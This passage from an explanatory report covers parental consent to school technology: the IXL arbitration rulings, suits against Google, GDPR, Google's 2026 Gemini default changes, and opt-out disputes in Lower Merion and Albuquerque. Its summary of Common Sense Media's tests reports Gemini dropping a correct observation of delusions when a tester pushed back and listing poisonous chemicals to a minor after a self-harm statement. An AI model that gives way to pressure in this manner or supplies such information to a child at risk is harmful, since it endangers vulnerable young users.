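### Why the schools were not the parents' agents

An agent is someone who acts for another person and under that person's control. IXL argued that COPPA made the schools the parents' agents, so the schools' acceptance of the arbitration clause bound the parents too.

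In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2024), Judge Lin of the Northern District of California rejected IXL's argument that COPPA made schools the parents' agents. She found no language in the statute to that effect. The argument also failed under ordinary agency law, because the mothers had not chosen the company, directed the curriculum or told the districts what to sign. IXL's reading would also have had the strange result that schools could sign away the privacy rights of a ten-year-old but not those of a fifteen-year-old, to whom COPPA doesn't apply.

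She added that an agent's authority has limits. In an earlier California case, a man had authorized his nephew to make health care decisions for him. The nephew signed a nursing home's arbitration agreement, and the court held that this authority did not extend to giving up a jury trial. Similarly, a school authorized to agree to data collection can do so without giving up the family's right to sue.

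IXL warned that if schools could not bind pupils to its terms, it could not enforce any of them, including the ban on reverse engineering its software. Judge Lin answered that a district can accept the terms itself and enforce them through classroom rules. This seems right, and it shows that a company needs little from parents for the software to work.

The FTC supported the mothers in both courts, though its position shifted slightly. According to Ferguson, the 2024 brief suggested that schools can act as parents' agents for COPPA's own notice and consent requirements. The 2025 brief says only that the rule does not forbid this, and leaves open which circumstances, "if any", would justify presuming that a school is the parents' agent. In both briefs, the FTC argued that this authority could not extend to an arbitration clause.

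On April 13, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld this part of Judge Lin's decision in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026). The judges explained that under California law, a company cannot prove that someone is an agent by pointing to that person's own claim to be one. The schools had said they could speak for the parents, and only about data collection, but the parents had not said so. The judges read the 1999 paragraph as letting a company presume that a school had *obtained* the parents' consent, not as letting the school consent in their place.

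Many school software contracts may contain a similar warranty, but after this decision it is very weak evidence of what parents agreed to. Goldman points out that IXL could in theory sue a school whose warranty was false, but suing schools would drive away customers. The clause mostly shifts blame to a district that may never have read it. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC took the opposite view, that businesses are responsible for complying with COPPA, not schools or parents.

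The decision does not settle whether a school may authorize data collection, because the mothers had not sued under COPPA. But the judges stressed that the rule requires a way to verify that the person who consents is the child's parent. Lawyers who want to end school authorization will probably quote that passage.

### Accepting the terms by carrying on

IXL's second argument was more successful. Under a section of the California Civil Code, a person who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a transaction also consents to its obligations, to the extent that the person knows or ought to know the facts. The mothers' complaint referred to IXL's terms throughout and described their children's use of IXL in the present tense. From this, IXL argued that the mothers knew about the arbitration clause, let their children keep using the product, and so accepted the clause.

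Judge Lin had disagreed because school attendance is mandatory in Kansas. In her view, a parent who doesn't pull a child out of public school, or tell the child to stop using part of the curriculum, has not voluntarily accepted anything. IXL had to prove voluntary acceptance, and it had offered no evidence.

The Ninth Circuit reversed her on this point. No California court had decided who must prove voluntariness under that section, so the judges had to predict how the state's highest court would rule. They relied mainly on two decisions by lower appeals courts, one of which held that a person resisting an arbitration clause must show that their agreement was not voluntary. The Ninth Circuit therefore placed the burden on the mothers and sent the case back.

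Judge Lin now has to find out, for each mother:

- whether and when she learned of the terms, or should have
- whether the version she knew about contained a similar arbitration clause
- whether her child kept using IXL afterward
- whether that continued use also accepted arbitration for the period before it
- whether the use was voluntary

The mothers may still win on any of these. As of June 2026, Law360's running list of its stories on the case, *Shanahan et al v. IXL Learning, Inc*, had no entries after the April decision.

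The decision is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent, though other judges may find it persuasive. In *Ninth Circuit Makes Arbitration Easier*, the law firm Miller Nash expects the decision to help companies enforce arbitration clauses in online terms and to make class actions over data harder to sustain.

Acceptance by continued use is an unannounced opt-out. A family is bound unless it stops its child from using software that her teacher has assigned. Perversely, parents who read the terms because they are worried or plan to sue are more likely to be bound than parents who know nothing about them, because reading the terms supplies proof that they knew. A district that conscientiously emails every family a link to the terms could be creating that proof for the company.

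A company would find it hard to use the same argument to show that parents of children under 13 had agreed to data collection, because COPPA requires verifiable parental consent and a child's continued logins don't verify it. COPPA is no obstacle for older pupils, and some company will probably try the argument with them.

### Does Kansas make anyone use IXL?

The Ninth Circuit gave two reasons for doubting that the mothers had been forced. First, the law often compels people to make contracts, such as car insurance, and those contracts are still valid. Second, Kansas law requires children to attend school but not to use IXL.

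The insurance comparison is weak. A driver has to buy insurance, but she can compare companies, read her own policy and choose between them. The district chooses the math software, and a parent can't pick another supplier for her child. A closer comparison would be a state that assigned every driver to one insurer, sent the policy to someone else, and treated driving to work as agreement to its terms. Even then, an adult could give up driving more easily than a ten-year-old could give up school.

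The distinction between attending school and using IXL is better, but it depends on what happens in the classroom. If IXL exercises count toward the grade, a pupil has to use IXL in practice, just as she has to sit the test, unless the teacher accepts an alternative such as a worksheet from anyone who asks for one. A judge can't determine from the attendance statute whether such an alternative exists. Judge Lin had inferred compulsion without evidence about what would happen to a child who declined, and the appeals judges were entitled to want that evidence.

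There is also good reason not to treat every school-related choice as involuntary just because attendance is compulsory. Parents make real choices about school trips, sports and photographs, and a rule that voided them would take away the little control parents have.

Parents shouldn't have to prove that no alternative existed. Those who never asked for one will struggle to do so, and most don't ask because they don't know they can. The district knows its own policy, and the company could have made the district tell families about it. A medical researcher has to tell volunteers at the start that they can leave without penalty, and can't later make them prove that leaving was impossible. A fairer rule would require the company to show that the school told families they could decline and offered equivalent work. Parents who carried on after that could reasonably be said to have accepted something,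 although it would still be odd if that included an arbitration clause.

Parents can rarely avoid the technology by changing schools either. Privacy International notes that nearby schools may belong to the same authority and use similar technology, and that home schooling depends on the parents' money, skills and free time.

A parent like Nora's father could protect himself by asking the school in writing to let his child do the work without the tutor. A refusal would be his best evidence. Few parents will think of this, so a right that depends on it will mostly protect those with lawyers.

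### The cases against Google

An earlier case had the opposite outcome on school authorization. In February 2020 New Mexico's attorney general, Hector Balderas, accused Google of using G Suite for Education, its email, storage and documents package for schools, to spy on pupils for commercial purposes without telling their parents. According to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*, Google replied that it had followed FTC guidance by obtaining consent through schools.

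Judge Nancy Freudenthal dismissed the suit that September. In her ruling, as quoted by SecurityWeek, she accepted that direct notice to parents might be better "in a perfect world", but held that the law requires only a reasonable effort. She was also persuaded that schools could obtain consent even when a company collects information for other commercial purposes as well. That is more permissive than the FTC's guidance from five months earlier, which ruled out other commercial purposes.

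Judge Freudenthal's decision and the Ninth Circuit's can both stand, because hers concerned data collection under COPPA and the Ninth Circuit's concerned an arbitration clause, and New Mexico is in a different federal circuit. But they differ on what a reasonable effort involves. Judge Freudenthal accepted that the effort could go through the school, while the Ninth Circuit emphasized that it must be aimed at reaching an actual parent.

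Judge Freudenthal described the school as an intermediary, which is supposed to ask parents and pass on their answer. Like the FTC in 1999, she noted that many schools already asked parents about internet access every year. But a school that gives authorization without asking parents is making the decision itself, and calling it an intermediary hides that. Even when a school has asked, an old form about internet access is weak evidence that parents consent to a chatbot that remembers what their child tells it.

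The same dispute is now before a court in San Francisco. In April 2025 Joel Schwarz and other parents sued Google over its school products. They say Google relies on its contracts with schools, which cannot replace parents' consent (heise, *Secret browser monitoring of schoolchildren?*). A ruling against Google could force a large share of the country's districts to change how they work, because nearly 70% of American schools use its tools (Dinzeo, 2025, *K-12 schools latest battleground in fight over Google's student data collection*).

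Google asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the case, arguing that schools' consent was sufficient and that COPPA overrides the parents' state-law claims, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The parents replied, in a filing that MLex (2025) quoted, that Google was turning laws meant to protect children into permission to take their information.

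COPPA overrides inconsistent state laws, but Ferguson has suggested that this might hurt companies. If COPPA gives parents a right to be asked, it could override any state law that lets schools buy software on parents' behalf without asking them. Google relies on the same provision to reach the opposite conclusion.

Judge Seeborg was due to consider the motion in October 2025, but it is unclear whether he has ruled. Law360's *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025), a page that tracks the case, listed no ruling as of June 2026. It didn't list the motion either, so this is weak evidence that he hasn't ruled.

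Other courts have not settled on an approach. In March 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco let parents proceed against PowerSchool, which manages student records, and recognized that students can reasonably expect schools' data to be used only for education (Local News Matters). In February 2026 a judge in another California district dismissed a similar suit against Renaissance Learning because the plaintiffs had not adequately stated their claims (Bloomberg Government, *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data*, 2026). Microsoft is asking a Washington state court to dismiss a case about Microsoft 365 and Minecraft Education, arguing in part that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy (Law360, *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*). On December 1, 2026, families filed a class action over the AI features in Google's school products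 (Tech Justice Law, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*, 2026).

### Why European law distrusts consent in schools

Recital 43 of the EU's GDPR, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, casts doubt on consent given to public authorities such as state schools. But consent is only one of several legal bases for using personal data.

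Under the GDPR, consent may also not count as freely given if people must agree to data use that a service doesn't need before they can use it. Suppose a district offers the AI tutor only to families who let the company train new models on their children's conversations. The tutor can teach fractions without that training, so a parent's consent would probably not count as freely given.

A European state school doesn't need consent for most of what it does with data, because it can rely on the legal basis for tasks in the public interest, which covers keeping registers and recording marks. It must show that the data use is necessary for the task and keep the data to a minimum. If the risk is likely to be high, it must first assess whether the plan is necessary and proportionate. A pupil or parent can object on grounds specific to their situation, and the school must then stop unless it has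 compelling reasons to continue.

Privacy International observes that schools around the world are introducing facial recognition, generative AI and other data-intensive tools on the basis of "consent", by making some attempt to ask parents whether they mind. Parents' consent doesn't make an unnecessary tool necessary, though a school may see asking as the more respectful approach. The GDPR's duty to minimize data applies whether or not parents agree.

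IXL's contract used the language of parental consent but did not involve parents. The European approach is more candid because the school admits that it makes the decision and has to justify it. The drawback is that parents who simply dislike the AI tutor cannot refuse consent, and an objection that applies equally to every child in the class may not succeed. How well this approach protects children depends on whether schools write honest assessments and whether regulators read them.

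### The case for letting schools decide

Schools choose textbooks, seating plans and reading lists without asking each family, and few parents would want to be asked. Goldman expects companies worried by the IXL rulings to push schools to collect more signatures in "a blizzard of back-to-school paperwork". A company could then use a signed form as a defense even if the parent had not read it.

Schools can also be better judges of a product than parents. A district can ask for a security audit, run a trial in two classrooms and drop a company that behaves badly, none of which a single parent can do. A district with a million pupils also has some bargaining power over a contract, while a parent can only accept or refuse the terms.

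An opt-in rule also makes access unequal by leaving out children whose parents never answer. This is a serious problem for software that a class uses every day, because the teacher would have to prepare a second lesson for those children.

The expertise argument works only if the district used its expertise. Nothing in the IXL rulings suggests that anyone in the two Kansas districts weighed the arbitration clause, and the judge had to infer that the districts had accepted the terms at all. An official who clicks through a company's standard terms applies no more expertise than a parent who does the same.

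In the best version of school authorization, a district would decide openly on its own public authority, rather than on behalf of parents, and answer to its elected board for the decision. Its authority would then extend as far as its job does. That job includes choosing software to teach fractions and agreeing to the collection of data the software needs to work. It doesn't include waiving a family's right to go to court or letting a company use a child's conversations to build products for other customers. The district's authority also wouldn't settle whether, as some parents believe, the Constitution lets them take a child out of lessons they object to.

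Goldman would prefer a state law that removes the need for individual consent and, in return, holds companies to strict minimum standards, though he doubts they would agree to this. The standards could include a ban on using pupils' data for anything except the lesson, public notice of every tool, and a limit on which contract terms can bind a family. The law could also apply to whole grades, so that Nora's protection wouldn't end when she turned thirteen halfway through the school year.

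## Google's Gemini in Classroom: a default changed twice in 2026

In August 2026 Google changed a default in Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork, and some administrators learned only afterward that their pupils now had a chatbot next to their assignments. IXL, by contrast, had sent its terms to school districts before relying on their agreement. In November, after months of complaints, Google announced that it would reverse the default, but it did not ask parents or children before either decision.

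The August change extended an old permission to new people. It did not turn Gemini on for every schoolchild, and it was not when pupils under 18 first got access, though people often describe it in one of these ways.

### Three products with separate settings

Google offers schools three related products. The Gemini app is a general chatbot. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, makes study materials from documents the user supplies. Gemini in Classroom is a tab inside Classroom that connects the other two to a class's materials and assignments. Administrators can control each product separately, for the whole district or for particular groups of accounts.

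In June 2024, Google began offering Gemini on American school accounts to pupils aged 13 and over and let administrators decide whether to allow it, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). Data Phoenix's *Google is enabling Gemini access to teens* adds that it was off by default. The company removed the age limit a year later, according to Google's *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025).

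Google also planned to turn Gemini on by default in the summer of 2025. LHRIC, a regional technology service for New York schools, told administrators in *Google Workspace for K-12* to opt out by August 1. Google did not go through with the plan, according to Robbie Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney runs AI testing at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for children.

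Google built Gemini in Classroom for teachers, then extended it to students aged 18 and over from December 1, 2025 (Google, 2025). On June 24, 2026, Google still described the Gemini tab as a feature for teachers and students in higher education (Google, 2026).

### The August change

Google announced the extension to younger pupils at the end of June, around an education technology conference in Orlando. Google's *Launch Guide* (2026) lists Gemini in Classroom as "now available for all ages", although the next column marks it as still to come. The entry gives no date and mentions no default. Mennuti's *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (2026) referred readers to the guide for all of Google's announcements.

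On August 4, Google (2026) told administrators that pupils of all ages would get the tab, on by default, from August 10 on the web and from August 17 on mobile devices. Administrators who first heard of it from this notice had six days to act before the web rollout.

A pupil saw the tab only if her group of accounts had Gemini in Classroom turned on, along with either the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Pupils saw no change in districts that had never given them the app or Notebook, or that had already turned off Gemini in Classroom for them. If a district had allowed the app only in its high schools, its kindergartners did not get the tab.

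If Nora's district had allowed the Gemini app for seventh graders and never changed the setting for Gemini in Classroom, the tab would have appeared in her account in August. She could have used it to turn her teacher's materials into flashcards and quizzes. When she hovered over an assignment due soon, she would have seen a button for getting help learning with Gemini.

*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports Google's defense that its June announcement had given schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any point. But the notice period fell during the summer holidays. Michael Martin, the new principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally set aside time to evaluate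 a new technology, but this time they had to decide almost immediately whether to ban it.

Like a parent who receives an opt-out letter, the district had to act if it wanted to refuse. The tab appeared whether an administrator had read the notice and approved or had missed it.

### How a setting for adults came to cover children

The older version of Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, a help page for administrators, states that only users marked as 18 or over can use the feature, and that it is on by default for them. A school administrator who read that page in the spring had little reason to do anything, because leaving the setting on gave teachers the tool and no younger pupil could use it either way. After the August change, Google described the setting as on by default for users of all ages. If an administrator had left it on because it applied only to adults, it was now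 on for twelve-year-olds too.

In its August notice, Google describes the new users as pupils whose administrators had already granted them access to Gemini in Classroom. But Google had not allowed administrators to grant access to anyone under 18, so it was counting its own default as a grant of access.

The requirement that the app or Notebook already be on is a better argument for Google. Someone in the district had probably decided deliberately to let those pupils use one of them, and a pupil with the Gemini app could already paste her homework into it in another browser window. On this view, the tab only saved her a few clicks. But saving a few clicks matters a lot to a twelve-year-old with hard homework, and a district might accept a chatbot for one supervised project and still not want it beside every assignment.

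Under a rule that permission lapses when a product changes substantially, Google would have had to start with the tab off for pupils under 18, explain what the tab did and wait for each district to agree. This would have been technically easy, since administrators already mark which accounts belong to minors. The same notice includes instructions for putting younger pupils in a separate group and turning the tab off for them.

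Earlier refusals should still carry over under this rule, because a district that kept the tab from adult students has not agreed to give it to children. Google did respect those refusals, but it was wrong to also carry over default settings that districts had never changed.

The rule can't apply to every update, because administrators would have too many minor changes to approve. It needs a short list of changes that require a new decision, such as a new age group, a new use of pupils' data or a new function like open-ended chat. The August change would have required one because it involved a new age group.

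If Nora's father had already given permission for the Gemini app, the district would decide whether to ask him again about the tab, because Google's settings don't involve him.

| Period | Gemini in Classroom for pupils under 18 | What a district administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to August 9, 2026 | Unavailable | Allow or block it for adults only |
| From August 10, 2026 | On, if the app or Notebook was already on for them | Turn it off |
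| Once the November plan takes effect | Off | Turn it on |

Google decided what each row would be, and administrators could only respond. Parents and pupils have no switch in any of them.

### What a district agrees to when it turns Gemini on

Common Sense Media tested the school version of Gemini seven months before the August change. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates that version high risk overall. Of the eight principles assessed, five were rated high risk, including safety and effectiveness, and two moderate. Only the use of data was rated low risk, because Google doesn't use pupils' conversations for advertising or to train its models.

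The testers tried 13 mental health topics. Gemini often missed signs of psychosis, mania and ADHD unless the tester stated them plainly in a short conversation. In one test it correctly identified delusions, then backed down when the tester insisted nothing was wrong. In another, a tester using an under-18 account made a statement about self-harm. Gemini responded appropriately, but listed poisonous household chemicals in the next exchange.

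Another weakness was that Gemini gave the same answers to everyone marked as under 18, from kindergarten to the last year of high school, and wrote at an eleventh-grade level. Common Sense Media recommends no AI up to age 5, direct supervision from 6 to 12, and independent use only from 13, with clear rules. A district can approximate these limits by choosing which grades get Gemini, but it can't give ten-year-olds a version written for their age.

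These were adversarial tests, designed to find failures, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often an ordinary pupil would meet one. Google may also have improved the system since January. It points to stricter content policies for under-18s and an introduction to responsible use for younger pupils. The testers also found that Gemini was generally accurate on core school subjects, consistently told pupils that it was a computer and refused romantic role-play.

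The most important finding for consent is that administrators can choose who gets Gemini but not what pupils talk about with it. A district that turns it on for help with fractions also turns it on for a conversation about self-harm at midnight, and has no technical means of allowing one without the other. The district therefore consents to much more than it probably intended, regardless of how often Gemini fails.

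### The November announcement

On November 3, Google announced the opposite default in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), a post by Chris Phillips, who runs its education business. Its main commitment, as quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026), is that access to the tools will be "entirely off" for K-12 accounts until administrators "explicitly turn them on". This covers the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. Administrators will enable each one separately, according to *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* (Constantin, 2026).

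The change had not taken effect by early December 2026. On December 1, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) still described the requirement as a future step. Google told the news agency AFP that it would begin in the United States and then extend the new controls worldwide, but had not set a date (Kitson, 2026, *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default*). LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives the start as January. The August default presumably stands until the change takes effect.

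Google has not yet said what will happen to districts where Gemini is already on. Read literally, the announcement means that Gemini will be reset to off in every district, which would cancel the permissions Google extended in August. If Google instead treats existing settings as explicit decisions, those permissions will remain and the new default will mostly affect districts that never had Gemini on.

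With Gemini off by default, Google would be closer to its competitors. Jiang compares their defaults at the start of the school year:

- Microsoft's Copilot arrives switched off for pupils. An administrator can turn it on for those aged 13 and over, and younger pupils can't use it at all.
- OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students. Its version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts, outside the district's control.
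- Anthropic bars minors from its Claude chatbot and offers its classroom product only to teachers.

Gemini was the only one of these chatbots open to pupils of every age. Even after November, a district will still be able to turn it on for six-year-olds, which Microsoft does not allow with its own chatbot. A company age limit protects children whose district is careless, but it also overrides a district with a good plan for supervised use. The case for a limit is strongest for the youngest pupils, since Gemini's answers are too complex even for most older ones.

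Children may also be able to use a company's chatbot even when the company withholds its school product from them. Martin pointed out that nearly all his students already have access to AI on their phones.

### Search with AI or no Search

The November announcement gave critics of the August default much of what they had asked for on Gemini, but it caused a new dispute over Search. Phillips told reporters that schools wanting AI off have "the choice to not have Search on at all". In other words, Google will not offer pupils its search engine without AI features.

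Google clarified the same day that schools can leave the Gemini products off and still use Search, LA School Report reported, though some headlines had suggested otherwise. Schools can't remove AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, or AI Mode, which is more like a chatbot. A district that wants its pupils to have no generative AI, as New York and Los Angeles do for younger pupils during their pauses, therefore has to give up Google Search.

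Common Sense Media's results were worse for AI search than for Gemini. According to Torney, AI Overviews and AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments testers tried. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk. The group gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable". A capable chatbot will do most homework unless its maker prevents it, so the homework result is less surprising than it sounds. But it means a school can block Gemini to stop pupils from copying answers and still leave them a tool that supplies answers in the search results.

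Google's answer to this is Guided Learning, which takes pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving the solution. Google planned to start testing it in Search at some American schools in November. The idea is sensible, but when Common Sense Media tested the same mode in Gemini, pupils could easily switch out of it, and it wrote whole essays on request. The version in Search may be stricter.

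Google describes the November change as giving schools "more choice, not less". It has a point, because Torney had complained in August that nobody could turn off the AI in Search. Schools had no official way to remove it, and they will now at least be able to turn off Search as a whole. Google can also argue that it doesn't owe schools any particular version of its search engine.

Critics say the choice leaves out the option schools want. New York City's school system had asked Google to disable AI Overviews for pupils. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a "cynical effort" to hold districts "hostage", and noted that it came soon after the country's two largest districts had restricted AI. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using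 its search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI". *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic who could see a business reason for the policy but not an educational one.

Whether this is pressure or just an offer depends on the starting point. The search engine schools had in early 2026 already included AI, so by that comparison Google is adding an off switch. But compared with the search engine schools had built their lessons around for two decades, Google added AI they hadn't asked for and now makes them accept it to keep the rest. The second comparison is fairer, because a company shouldn't be able to make a bundle acceptable by imposing it first and asking for agreement later.

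Google could probably turn off AI-generated answers in Search for schools, which weakens its case. Los Angeles has reportedly been blocking AI Overviews with another company's app, and New York says it has already disabled AI Mode on pupils' Chromebooks. Phillips told *The New York Times* that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". That may be true of the systems that find and rank results, but schools are objecting to the generated answers.

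The bundle also makes the new opt-in less meaningful. Districts may well leave Gemini off, because people tend to keep defaults and few teachers will complain about not having a chatbot they never had. But teachers will complain immediately if Search is off, so most districts will probably turn it back on quickly. Google will then have a record of each of those districts explicitly choosing a product that includes AI, which would be very weak evidence that they wanted the AI.

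Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told districts to use the chance to replace Google Search with alternatives that better protect pupils' privacy. Replacing Search is easier than leaving Classroom, where teachers store their assignments. If enough large districts switched, Google might offer an AI-free version after all. A small district has no such leverage, and it would need to check that the replacement doesn't add its own AI answers.

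A better rule would require a separate switch for any AI feature that a company can reasonably remove from a product schools already use. A company that didn't provide a switch would have to prove that it couldn't reasonably remove the feature. Common Sense Media's findings suggest that the rule should also apply to features within Gemini, so that a district could allow help with schoolwork but turn off emotional support.

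Bundling matters even more if districts let families refuse. Suppose Nora's father tells the school that he doesn't want her using generative AI. If administrators can turn Search on or off for groups of pupils, as they can with Gemini, the school could put Nora in a group without Search. She would then be the only one in her class who can't look things up on Google. According to Phillips, pupils without access will see a message from their school that Search isn't available, so Nora would reasonably conclude that her school or her father had taken it away.

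## Parents who ask to opt out: Lower Merion, Albuquerque and Mahmoud v. Taylor

An administrator can turn off Search for Nora by moving her account into another group. If her father objects to the laptop itself, or to a test that records her voice, someone has to teach or test her another way. In 2026, parents in two American districts asked for such alternatives.

### Lower Merion

Lower Merion, an affluent suburb of Philadelphia, has about 8,600 pupils. Its school district began giving every pupil a device in 2011, under regulations that required principals to accommodate families who declined. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion parents are in a standoff with the school district* (2026) describes how Yair Lev, a cardiologist with two young children in the district, started a petition to keep the right to decline. About 200 parents had signed by mid-April, and more than 600 people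 eventually did.

Their reasons were secular. They thought the software taught badly, children played games or watched films in class, and too much screen time was harming their development. One father said his children had made no progress in math with an online program and had learned it with pencil and paper at a private tutoring center. AI was a smaller part of the complaint. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion’s technology policy is an unconstitutional ‘digital free-for-all’* (2026) reports that the families who later sued also said chatbots on the devices encouraged cheating. But pupils at school mostly use AI tools on school devices, so a right to refuse the device would in practice be a right to refuse most student-facing AI.

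The superintendent, Frank Ranelli, answered that the district couldn't run a separate room for 20 or 30 children while the rest of the school did something else. His colleague Megan Shafer said that in 2011 a school could teach an objector the way it had taught everyone until then, but it could no longer offer "an equivalent experience" because the lessons had since changed to fit the devices.

In June the board voted 7–2 to repeal the old policy. Anna Shurak, who chairs its policy committee, said opting out had never been possible and that parents had misread a rule about taking devices home (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Lower Merion school board repealed its technology policy* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with what Shafer had said in April, or with the fact that Lev had taken his younger son off his kindergarten iPad under the old policy and the school had given the boy other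 work. *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Lev told the court that doing complicated math problems by hand became his son's favorite part of the day. A plaintiff's account of a small child is weak evidence of how much the boy learned, but it does show that a school could make the arrangement for one pupil.

The district reduced technology use for all students instead of offering individual opt-outs. Under a policy it adopted on August 17, it no longer assigns devices to children in kindergarten through second grade, and third and fourth graders use them only in class. Guidelines suggest typical daily limits, from under 30 minutes in third grade to 120 minutes in high school. Seventh and eighth graders can skip computer-based homework without penalty, and parents can restrict the devices at home. One mother, a lawyer, objected that the policy still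 "sets no enforceable limit" on her seven-year-old's use (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New technology policy at Lower Merion will scale back* (2026)).

Nine days later seven families sued, only three of which still had children in the district's schools. They want a court order that lets parents decline or limit devices, and they asked for a preliminary injunction to allow this while the case continues. FOX 29's *'Clearly an issue of privacy'* reported in early September that school had started without opt-outs and that nobody knew when the judge would rule. The judge does not seem to have ruled by early December.

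### Albuquerque

Amira is a program that listens to children read aloud and catches their mistakes. It tests and tutors them and screens them for dyslexia. New Mexico has required it for kindergarten through second grade since the 2025–26 school year. Robbins (2026) reports in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* that the state moved to Amira after the program's maker acquired Istation, the schools' previous provider. A legislative analyst told a committee in May that it was unclear how the state had vetted the new tool.

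Albuquerque, the state's largest district, went beyond the requirement by also recording third graders and four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten weekly through headsets, according to the local reporter Jones.

Parents there asked for something narrower than the Lower Merion families did. Sally DeRadke, the mother of a second grader, told Robbins that she wanted her child assessed, because early tests catch learning difficulties, but not by an AI tool. She objected that a company had recorded her child's voice for a year without her knowledge, and she did not know where the recordings were or how they were being used. Other parents worried that the program would misjudge children who aren't native English speakers.

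A parent who asked who had decided this could get several answers. The superintendent, Gabriella Durán Blakey, said on August 3 that the district was just following the state's guidance. The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Assessment and Accountability Program Requirements Memorandum* (2025) told districts that they must assess every pupil and that the state had no allowance for parents to opt out. Amira Learning's *Amira Data Privacy* says that districts control the data and choose the privacy settings. The company's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual* also has a section on consents that districts provide to the company, which sounds like the school authorization that IXL relied on.

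Blakey's answer was fair for the youngest grades until the next day, August 4, when the state let districts use a paper test or apply for a waiver to use another assessment. It never applied to third graders and four-year-olds, because the state had not required anyone to test them with Amira. Santa Fe and Los Alamos had already stopped using the program. Los Alamos went back to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person, after its superintendent said she couldn't tell families who had access to the recordings.

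Albuquerque's school district kept using Amira. On August 19, parents and other advocates brought the school board nearly 800 signatures calling for a halt. They also pointed out that the district's opt-out form didn't mention AI. A week later, the district said it would make fewer recordings and delete more of them (KUNM's *THURS* (2026), a local radio bulletin). Jones reports that the company deleted all recordings from earlier school years and sent a certificate to prove it, and that the district promised to delete new assessment recordings within 48 hours.

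Thirty-five state lawmakers from both parties then asked the education department to require parental consent before anyone collects such data (Romero, 2026, *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*). Eighteen of the state's 189 districts and charter schools had chosen another test by September 1. The department replied that Amira isn't a chatbot and doesn't generate content. That distinction matters for some risks, since Amira can't drift into a conversation about self-harm as Gemini did in Common Sense Media's tests, but a narrow program can collect recordings as easily as a general one.

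Both the department and the company say the recordings are not voiceprints, which are digital templates that identify a speaker. They may well be right about how the company uses the recordings, but someone could later make a voiceprint from one, so a parent's worry depends mostly on how long the recording exists. In November the state proposed a privacy rule for pupils' data. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, reports that the rule would permit some training of AI on that data and would not apply to existing contracts, which presumably include Amira's.

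The program also has points in its favor. Albuquerque's first and second graders had their highest reading scores since at least 2021, with 34% of first graders and 39% of second graders proficient. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the scores came from Amira, which had only just replaced the earlier test. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, compares the backlash to the fear that led families to refuse measles vaccines, and warns that children will miss early help with reading. This is a good argument against parents who want no screening at all, but a much weaker one against DeRadke, who asked for a different test.

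### Mahmoud v. Taylor

Parents in disputes like these often cite Mahmoud v. Taylor, a Supreme Court decision from June 2025. During the 2022–23 school year, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with LGBTQ+ characters to its elementary English lessons. At first it told parents about the books and excused children whose families objected. It then stopped doing so, saying there were too many requests to manage. Muslim and Christian parents sued, asking the board to notify them in advance and let their children leave the lessons. They did not ask it to remove the books.

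The parents won by six votes to three. The majority relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Amish case, and held that a school burdens parents' religious freedom when it requires their children to take part in instruction that threatens to undermine the beliefs the parents want to pass on. A school can do this only if it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way of achieving its aim. The board failed that test, partly because it still excused children from other lessons, such as sex education.

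In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that giving parents notice and opt-outs for every lesson they might object to would "impose impossible administrative burdens on schools". She also expected some districts, especially poor ones, to drop contested material rather than manage the objections.

The ruling was preliminary, but the case ended in a consent judgment on February 19, 2026, that permanently requires the board to give advance notice and allow opt-outs (ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling elsewhere. In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the Lexington schools to do the same for a kindergartner's father, after asking whether the lessons would "substantially interfere with the religious development" of the child (Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Parent Can Opt Kindergartner Out of LGBTQ+ Studies* (2025)).

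*Mahmoud* does little for the parents in Lower Merion or Albuquerque, because the right it recognizes comes from the First Amendment's protection of religion. In *Yoder*, the Court remarked that the Amish would have had no such claim if they had rejected modern schooling on philosophical grounds like Thoreau's. Under *Mahmoud*, a mother who sincerely objects to a storybook on religious grounds does not need evidence that it harms anyone, but a father who thinks a tablet is ruining his daughter's concentration has no right to refuse it, even if he has excellent evidence.

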